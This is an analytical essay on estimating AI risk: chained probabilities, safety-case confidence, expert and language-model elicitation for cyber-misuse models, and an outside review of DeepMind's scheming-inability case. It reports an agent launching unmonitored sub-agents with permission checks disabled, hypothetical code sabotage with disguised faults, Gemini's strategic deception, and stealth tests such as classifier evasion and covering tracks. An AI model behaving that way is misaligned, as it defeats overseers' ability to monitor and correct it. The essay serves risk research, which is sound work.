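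*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, describes a smaller incident with a similar pattern. Outdated instructions led an agent on a sensitive computer cluster to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and the incident was discovered only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The lack of monitoring therefore weakened both the oversight of the agents and the evidence about propensity.

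The payments company can look for shared causes like these by listing every safeguard that each of its settings, accounts and teams could disable.

### Adding up the routes

Dependence has the opposite effect when the question is whether at least one of several routes leads to harm. Take eight pathways, the number Anthropic lists for misaligned models, and give each an invented probability of 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them ends in harm can't exceed the sum, 4%, and it can't be lower than the most probable pathway:

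$$\max_i P(R_i) \;\le\; P(R_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } R_8) \;\le\; \sum_i P(R_i)$$

If eight independent pathways each have a 0.5% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁸, or 3.9%. If a shared cause triggers either all eight or none, the chance is only 0.5%, though the harm might be much worse.

Adding the probabilities of the routes to harm never understates the total risk, however the routes are related, but multiplying the probabilities of the links within a route can understate that route's risk.

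A limit on risk should apply to the total across pathways, because results reported against a limit for each pathway can mislead. A company with a limit of 1% per pathway could meet that limit on all eight and still face a total risk of almost 4%. It could even split a 4% pathway into eight narrower ones and report that each is under the limit.

### Confidence in a safety argument

A safety case usually needs many claims to be true at once, for example that the testers elicited the model's full capabilities, that the tasks resembled real ones, and that the monitors were running. If ten such claims are independent and each has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

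The arithmetic is the same as for the links, but here a small product weakens the safety case. If the same careful team did all the work, its claims will tend to be true together, and the probability that all ten hold could be as high as 95%. If no two claims can be false at once, it could be as low as 50%. Assuming independence can badly understate the risk from a chain of links, but it will often understate the confidence that the claims in a safety case deserve.

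*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more days, and the company to shut down the model within one more day. The paper assigns these three claims illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The argument also needs four supporting assumptions, such as that a successful rehearsal of the emergency protocol is evidence of how a real emergency would go. Including them lowers the confidence to about 20%.

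They also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about all the components and subtracts the total from 100%. The result was below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. This "sum of doubts" method gives the lower Fréchet bound. Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but the bound holds without it.

For this one fragment to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven components would need about 99.3% by either method. They expect that to be extremely difficult for any of these claims, and a complete safety case has many more components. They also note that the claims may not be independent, since the same budget and team could support the monitoring, the update and the shutdown.

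Both methods penalise thoroughness. When a developer writes down an assumption that had been implicit, the calculation gains another factor below one, so the confidence falls even though the argument is no weaker. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach, let the analyst raise the result by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems.

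Adding a second argument that works in a different way is a better remedy. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and we have 60% confidence in each, the chance that at least one is sound is 84%. The four links allow for such alternative arguments, because breaking any one link prevents the sabotage. To rely on the argument that "the agent has no access", the payments company needs every claim behind it to be true, but it doesn't also need to prove that the agent would never try.

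### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the best-known chain of this type in AI safety to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the chain is conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
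| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

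Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such a catastrophe, thinks calculations like this tend to come out too low, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

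Yudkowsky's first complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), is that forecasters fail to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. The payments example has the same structure, with conditional probabilities that climb from 10% to 79%. Trump's win can't prove that 1.6% was unreasonable, since unlikely things happen, and the markets had months of news that Silver lacked. But the win and the markets suggest that the probabilities Silver gave the later stages were too low, given the earlier ones.

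He also argues that people avoid very high probabilities for fear of overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' 75% implied roughly 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, which might have looked overconfident without a market to support them. If six stages each deserve 95%, their product is 74%. A forecaster who won't go above 80% gets 26%, and could lower the answer further by adding stages. Another complaint is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same result.

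One reply is that the chain rule is always correct, so any error must come from the inputs or the list of routes. Avoiding extreme probabilities can also raise the result. The payments company's links are improbable, so a team that avoids extremes will set them too high. If each of four links deserved 1% and the team set each at 10%, the product would be 10,000 times too large. Long lists of routes can also exaggerate a risk. If an analyst won't put any route below 5%, twenty independent routes will give at least a 64% chance of harm.

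Carlsmith can answer the first complaint in part, because he made his probabilities explicitly conditional. It is harder to tell whether he fully imagined each condition. His result is sensitive to changes in those probabilities. Raising each one by ten percentage points, with a ceiling of 100%, gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. His later revision went in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but one person's change of mind is weak evidence of a general bias.

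An analyst can check the combined estimate by merging some stages and estimating them directly. The probabilities of Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to 25%. Without showing that figure, the analyst could ask a reader how likely a catastrophe is if the first three premises are true. If the reader answers 50%, either that estimate or one of the three probabilities needs to change.

The dispute also bears on Anthropic's current estimate of the risk from new kinds of biological weapons. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Anthropic breaks this risk into three steps. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon. Multiplying these gives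 a risk of one in 200,000 to one in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz objects that three steps are too few to make a catastrophe "highly unlikely", that Anthropic itself thinks attempts are probably under way, and that accidental releases have happened before. He also asks how many groups there are and how often each could try. The objection about attempts changes the estimate most. If the chance of an attempt were 50% and the other two figures stayed at the top of their ranges, the total risk from ten groups would be about 10% per decade. Because this chain is short, the plausibility of the first step's probability matters much more than the number of steps.

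### When the argument itself is wrong

A probability calculated from an argument applies only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this by splitting the probability of a catastrophe X according to whether the argument is sound (S) or not:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid S)\,P(S) + P(X \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

Suppose the payments company still believes its independent figure of one in 10,000, but accepts a 5% chance that the argument behind it is flawed. To estimate the risk in that case, the directors set the argument aside and ask how likely such a loss would be at a company like theirs. They settle on 2%. The corrected risk is

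$$0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001095$$

or about one in 900. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if further tests reduced the one in 10,000 to zero, the total would stay at one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues meant the formula for any very unlikely but catastrophic risk, and their test case was physics experiments that might, in theory, destroy the Earth. One analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the yearly risk from an American particle collider below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe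 a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That figure assumes the physics is right. The overall probability of disaster can be that small only if the chance that the physics is mistaken, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it is, is also that small.

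Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the calculation is more likely to mean the risk is higher than calculated than lower, because when the estimate is already tiny, practically any alternative is higher. For the payments company, allowing for a flaw that would reduce the risk to zero changes the total only from one in 10,000 to about one in 10,500, whereas allowing for a flaw that would raise the risk to 2% multiplies the total by eleven.

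The 5% and the 2% are harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones. They treat this as a minimum for the rate of serious errors, since many such errors never lead to a retraction. AI safety arguments are newer and have had less checking. Outside reviewers found counter-examples to a central claim in DeepMind's safety case, and Anthropic has had to correct its February report, so 5% doesn't look pessimistic. The 2% is even less certain, and the corrected risk is almost proportional to it. If it were 10% instead, the corrected risk would be about one in 200.

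A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't fail for the same reasons. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Established theories predict that any tiny black holes would vanish immediately. Any that survived would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which is unlikely. Even if they could, the long lives of very dense stars imply that they would grow slowly. If the payments company had two independent arguments for a risk of one in 10,000, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%. Its corrected risk would then be about one in 6,700.

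The correction makes little difference to an estimate that already accounts for the main doubts. The shared-cause calculation gave a risk of 2%. Adding a 5% chance that the argument has some other flaw, with a 2% risk if it does, leaves the estimate at 2%. The company should avoid counting the same doubt twice, once as a shared cause and again as a flaw in the argument.

### Choosing between a product, a bound and a shared-cause model

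Suppose the directors will accept a risk of one in 1,000 a year.

1. Calculate the product and the upper bound. If the bound is below the limit, this pathway passes without any assumption about how the links are related. If even the product is above it, the pathway fails unless there is good evidence that the links tend not to occur together. Here the limit lies between one in 10,000 and one in ten, so the relationship between the links matters.
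2. Look for anything that could make several links hold together, such as a test they all rely on, a common setting or the agent's awareness of being tested. Multiply only where each figure is properly conditional on the earlier links, or where the evidence comes from separate sources and the search finds no connection.
3. If someone can give a shared cause even a rough probability, calculate the risk with and without it and take the weighted average. If nobody can, use the lowest figure among the links it affects as a bound, and multiply that by the independent links. A simulation can help when the inputs are ranges.
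4. Add the other routes to the harm, including an allowance for unlisted ones.
5. Correct for a possible flaw in the argument, leaving out doubts that the shared-cause model already covers.

The shared-cause model puts the risk from the sabotage pathway at 2%, twenty times the limit. The company could take its access figure from permission records and test its reviewers with faults written by people. Only the ability and attempt figures would then depend on the agent's honesty in tests, and if the access and review links stayed at 10%, the risk would fall to about one in 2,800. A 5% chance of some other flaw, with a 2% risk if there is one, would raise it to about one in 750, which is over the limit even before the company adds the other routes. If an outside review halved the chance of a flaw, the risk would be about one in 1,200, leaving a small margin for the other routes.

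## Putting numbers on a pathway with expert estimates and simulation

Nearly all the probabilities given so far for the payments company are invented. A real company would have to get them from somewhere, and for most links it has few past cases to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step way to build such figures from past data, test scores and expert judgement. They work at SaferAI, a group that studies how to manage AI risks, and they have mainly tried the method on people who misuse AI for cyberattacks. For that kind of harm they multiply four factors:

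$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times a \times p \times d$$

Here N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the damage from a success. N and a determine how often people try, so they take the place of propensity. Capability, opportunity and oversight failure all go into p.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to defraud the payments company five times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the company $2 million. The company should expect to lose $2 million a year. Now suppose AI attracts ten more groups, raises the attempts to eight per group, doubles the success rate to 2%, and raises the cost of each success to $3 million. The expected loss rises about sevenfold, to $14.4 million a year, even though no single factor more than doubled.

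### The six steps

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its attacker, target and method. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, have been common in the past and could change with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, which they think is acceptable for a 12-month forecast.

**Analysts break each scenario into factors.** They split the chance of success into steps that must all succeed, and each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding. Smaller steps are easier to match to a test. But two experts may picture different routes through the same step, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

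**The baseline without AI** comes from past statistics and case studies, and an expert then reviews the estimates. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors. There is no equivalent baseline for an agent that sabotages code on its own, because this never happened before AI.

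The team uses benchmarks as indicators of AI capability because they are cheap and repeatable. Controlled trials and red-teaming reveal more, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model.

**Experts estimate how AI shifts each factor.** They imagine that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for an attacker with full access to that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone can then run the benchmark on a new model and look up the matching estimates.

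**Combine the estimates by simulation**, so that the result is a range rather than a single figure.

### How the experts give their estimates

The fifth step uses a version of the Delphi method. Experts first make estimates alone, so that the most confident person doesn't set everyone's starting point. They then compare estimates, discuss their reasons and each give a second estimate in private. The team combines these second estimates.

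For each factor, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, known together as a three-point estimate. The expert also says how confident they are that the truth lies between the two ends. The team then fits a curve to these answers. For quantities such as damage, it uses a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lower limit (l), its most likely value (m) and its upper limit (u):

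$$\text{mean} = \frac{l + 4m + u}{6}$$

Suppose a successful fraud would most likely cost $2 million, but could cost anywhere from $1 million to $15 million. The mean cost is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15)/6, or $4 million, twice the best guess. A company that multiplied only best guesses would therefore underestimate its expected loss.

This takes a lot of expert time. One scenario with ten factors and five tasks per factor needs 50 sets of answers from each expert and can take up to a month of part-time work. Broader questions allow larger panels. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, but ratings that broad can't provide estimates for the individual steps of a pathway.

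### Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its probability curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the product is.

In a simple version, a separate coin toss decides whether each of the four factors is half or double its middle value. Suppose the middle values multiply to a yearly loss of $2 million. In one case out of 16, all four factors are doubled and the loss is $32 million. In another, all four are halved and the loss is $125,000. The median is still $2 million, but the average is about $4.9 million, because the high results raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

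Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a simulation run from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects ten criminal groups with a 1% success rate, and another expects 40 groups with a 4% success rate. At five attempts per group, the first expects half a success a year and the second expects eight, an average of 4.25. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each value, the average would fall to about 3.1. An expert's general outlook is a shared cause that pushes several of their estimates in the same direction, and mixing the experts' answers would hide it.

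The simulated range reflects uncertainty about the average annual loss but doesn't show how much losses could vary from year to year. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean losing $10 million every year or having a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. The payments company's directors care mostly about the second case. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and they advise modelling those risks separately.

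### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they estimated the effect of AI in only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. A language model supplied the estimates for the other eight risk models.

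The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. The researchers compared a world without useful AI to worlds with AI at two levels of capability. "State of the art" meant the best scores they had in October 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturated" meant a model that could reliably solve every task.

State-of-the-art AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and saturated AI raised it further. Hobbyist phishing had the largest increase at the state-of-the-art level. The language model's explanation was that AI already helps to write personal messages and gather information about their recipients.

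The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage each contributed most to the increases in some models, but the number of attempts per attacker never did. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measured each one's share on a logarithmic scale. In the invented fraud example, the doubled success rate would account for 35% of the increase, the extra attempts for 24%, and the other two factors for about 21% each. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

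The estimated risk fell in two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated rationale was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But part of the fall came from the shape of its ranges. The baseline ranges often had a long upper tail, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetric ones. If the fraud estimate of $1 million to $15 million became $1 million to $3 million, the mean would halve from $4 million to $2 million even if the best guess stayed the same. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

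### Language models in place of experts

Nine risk models require thousands of estimates, far more than a small group of specialists can provide. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for panels of language models, which would be cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and easy to rerun and audit.

For the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare its answers with those of real experts.

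| | How the language model compared with the nine experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the panel | Smaller |
| Effect of solving harder tasks | Sometimes lowered the estimated risk, which makes little sense |
| Uncertainty about more capable AI | No clear pattern, whereas the experts became less certain |

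The close match on probabilities doesn't guarantee a close match on total risk, because errors in the other factors multiply. If the language model put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the experts' figure, its total would be one-eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low. But the experts' estimates could also be too high, since nobody knows the true figures.

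The smaller disagreement is not good evidence of accuracy either. Five roles played by one model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, much as the three skin tests shared a weakness. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results.

The human experts made odd judgements too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every task from the easiest to the hardest. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, but others hardly did so at all.

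### Wide bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think exact probabilities would give a false impression of precision for events that have never happened. They break a scenario into steps. Their simplified example is the misuse chain that Touzet and colleagues quoted:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

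Assessors then put the scenario into a likelihood band, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six levels of severity. A table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. A $1 billion loss falls in the second severity level, which starts at $200 million and ends at $7 billion. The payments company's earlier estimates of the sabotage risk would come out like this:

| Estimated yearly risk | Likelihood band | Risk level |
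|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 750 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 |

Few readers would mistake a band such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" for a measurement, but bands lose information. At this severity, yearly risks of 2% and 50% would both get a 5. The uncertainty also grows with each step. If each of the three terms in the formula lies between one in 100 and one in ten, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, which covers three bands.

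When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-justified estimate. The summary for each part of the system also shows its highest risk level instead of an average, so mild scenarios don't dilute a serious one. But ten scenarios at level 4 get the same summary level as one, even though their risks add up. Readers can see the difference only in a separate table that counts the scenarios at each likelihood and severity.

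### A network that updates on evidence

SaferAI's cyber models are simple Bayesian networks, in which each step depends on the step before it and on a benchmark score. They leave out many other connections. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but the models don't link the two. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modellers explain that each added connection would need more estimates from experts who already have many to make, and that they aren't sure the benefit would justify the extra work.

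Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want to use such networks more fully. Theirs would combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and revise its probabilities whenever new evidence arrives. A small network for part of the payments company's review process, with invented figures, shows how this works:

```
          Agent's skill at hiding faults
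              (high 20%, low 80%)
               /               \
              v                 v
     Second AI model      Human engineer
     misses the fault     misses the fault
               \               /
                v             v
             Fault gets past both
```

| Agent's skill | Second AI model misses | Human engineer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | 20% |
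| Low | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The arrows mean that the agent's skill affects both checks. Once the skill is known, the two checks fail independently. Before any test, the chance that a hidden fault gets past both is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 4.4%.

Now the company plants one fault written by the agent, and the second AI model misses it. This would happen half the time with a highly skilled agent and a tenth of the time otherwise, so the probability of high skill rises to

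$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%$$

After the AI model misses a planted fault, the estimated chance that the human engineer misses the agent's next hidden fault doubles from 12% to about 24%, even though nobody has tested the engineer. The chance that the next fault gets past both the model and the engineer rises from 4.4% to about 11%. If the model had caught the planted fault, that chance would have fallen to about 3%. With only a list of separate probabilities, we could not use the result of one check to update the estimate for the other.

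Jackson and colleagues also explain how to combine opinion with data. The modeller treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. If an expert puts the engineers' miss rate at 5% and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of 20 cases, it counts as one miss in 20. If the engineers then miss six of 40 planted faults, the combined estimate is seven in 60, or about 12%. The choice of weight can matter as much as the estimate itself. With a weight of 200 cases, the same test results would give a combined estimate of only about 7%.

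They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. The second contrast is too sharp, because SaferAI ran its Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network, using curves that came largely from expert judgement. Both the structure and the numbers of a network also need continual maintenance. An update spreads evidence only along the arrows somebody has drawn, so if the company had left out the agent's skill, the failed AI check would not have changed the company's view of the engineer.

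### Guesses presented as measurements

The obvious objection is that arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. The directors might treat an expected loss of $14.4 million like a figure from the company's accounts, even though it came from a few people's guesses about what criminals would do with a better model.

SaferAI argues that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard when reports use words like "significant" and "moderate". *Quantitative AI risk assessment* compares this with nuclear power. In 1966, experts recognised that a core meltdown could breach a large reactor's protective barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was improbable enough. The first big study to calculate the probabilities was heavily criticised when it appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of its findings in 1979, but critics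 were able to examine its assumptions. This is a good argument for publishing the numbers, though a much weaker one for acting on them. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the cyber study's exact figures for decisions.

Once a model solves the hardest benchmark task the experts considered, its score can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model, and any further estimate has to go beyond what the experts were asked. The study's "state of the art" also dates from October 2025, so it doesn't describe the models of late 2026. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, which matters a great deal for phishing.

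The estimates also assume that the tests brought out the models' full abilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests didn't, the estimated risk would be too low in every model at once, and that the probability of this would outweigh any other input. The current simulations leave out that probability, so their ranges are probably too narrow.

Other simplifications in the cyber models bias their estimates. Assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond with new protections makes the estimates too high, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack makes them too low. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

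A risk model should at least show where another test would reduce the uncertainty most. In the cyber study, though, the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the result gave little guidance about which to test next.

### Checking the estimates against events

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk model easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded damage doesn't change, some part of the model needs revision.

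This works better for common harms than for catastrophes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked about the final harm, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, instead of about each step. The study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower figure and 98.5% under the higher one, so observing one barely helps to choose between them. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without one to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

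Cyberattacks are common enough that estimates about them can be checked sooner. In the cyber study, the language model estimated that AI would hinder the most capable spies. But in November 2025, as Jackson and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. This is evidence against the idea that AI mostly hinders skilled attackers, although one campaign doesn't show that AI raised the total damage from espionage, and the group may not belong in the study's top category.

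Incident data from 2026 provides only a rough check of this kind. AI models improved throughout the year while attackers and defenders changed their methods, so a rise in attacks can't be attributed to one level of AI capability. Companies also hide some attacks and never notice others. A year with no rise would count against the study's largest predicted increases, unless better defences had cancelled them out. The incidents of July 2026, in which models attacked real targets during hacking tests, can't be used for this check because all nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker.

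Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before controlled trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, which they expect to be the cleanest test. The payments company could similarly ask its experts to predict the results of planted-fault tests. If the experts gave 90% ranges for 20 results and only 12 results fell inside, their ranges for the links nobody can test would probably be too narrow as well.

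## Arguing from one missing link: Google DeepMind's case and its outside review

An inability argument tries to break a pathway at its capability link, so the developer doesn't have to measure propensity. If the harm happens anyway, either the model had the capability after all or the harm didn't require it, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{model has the capability}) + P(\text{harm does not require it})$$

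Suppose the payments company argues that its agent can't disguise a harmful change. It estimates a 2% chance that its tests missed this skill, and a 5% chance that sabotage could succeed without disguise. From this argument, the company can conclude only that the risk is at most 7%. The true risk may be much lower, because harm also requires the other links in the pathway to hold, but even perfect tests of the agent would only lower this upper bound to 5%.

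### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a detailed argument of this kind about the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They considered three ways a scheming model might do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people towards bad decisions.

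They focused on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the model's own deployment, such as its permissions. The argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
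3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. DeepMind relied on expert opinion for the situational awareness requirement. The second premise rests on tests.

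The comparison with employees makes the argument depend on oversight as well as the model's abilities, because a model needs more stealth when people watch it more closely. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's case was really a control argument, which relies on safeguards working. DeepMind's oversight does not extend to customers who buy the model.

### The tests and later Gemini models

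DeepMind used five tests of stealth. The last column gives the outside reviewers' view of how much each one reveals.

| Test | What the model tries to do | Value as evidence about stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Subvert a task, then alter or delete the traces | Fairly strong |
| Classifier evasion | Phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Fairly strong |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break customer-support rules to work faster, despite occasional checks | Limited, since a poor planner would fail too |
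| Oversight pattern | Exploit a pattern in the oversight | Weak |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person to a bad decision unnoticed | Weak, since it mostly tests persuasion |

Another eleven tests covered situational awareness. In one, the model's settings limit the length of its output, and the task requires a longer one. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

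Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the two most informative stealth tests, but it scored above the human baseline on two of the five. DeepMind warned that its human baselines were rough and called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

These results are from 2025. In November of that year, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave results for the next-generation model, Gemini 3 Pro. It solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

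Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this propensity very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

If a later model gains those capabilities, that reassurance no longer holds, and the model's propensity to scheme matters much more. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% with an auditor designed for red-teaming. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5.

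Google has since given the argument a more formal role. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described the misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as acceptable. A model that reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness needs periodic assessments of its remaining misalignment risk, which may consider its propensities and the company's defences. The stealth part of that threshold is the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". That sounds much easier to reach than top human-level stealth, so the new rule is probably more cautious than the 2025 argument.

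### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of people writing a safety case to look for evidence that supports it.

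They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. It lays out a case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. An argument explains why smaller claims together establish a larger one, and evidence supports the smallest claims. Each step also needs a side-claim that justifies it, for example that the list of smaller claims is complete.

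Reviewers then attach defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step if they were true. The writers must answer each defeater, or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why they accept it. The goal is a case in which no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. A simplified version of DeepMind's case, with one defeater on each branch, looks like this:

```
The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
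├── Severe harm needs both stealth and situational awareness
│   ├── It needs top human-level stealth
│   │   ├── Evidence: threat modelling and examples
│   │   └── Defeater: an AI may act faster than people can respond
│   └── It needs basic situational awareness
│       ├── Evidence: expert consensus
│       └── Defeater: the prompt may supply the missing knowledge
└── The model lacks at least one of them
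    ├── It lacks top human-level stealth
    │   ├── Evidence: five tests
    │   └── Defeater: the human baselines are few and noisy
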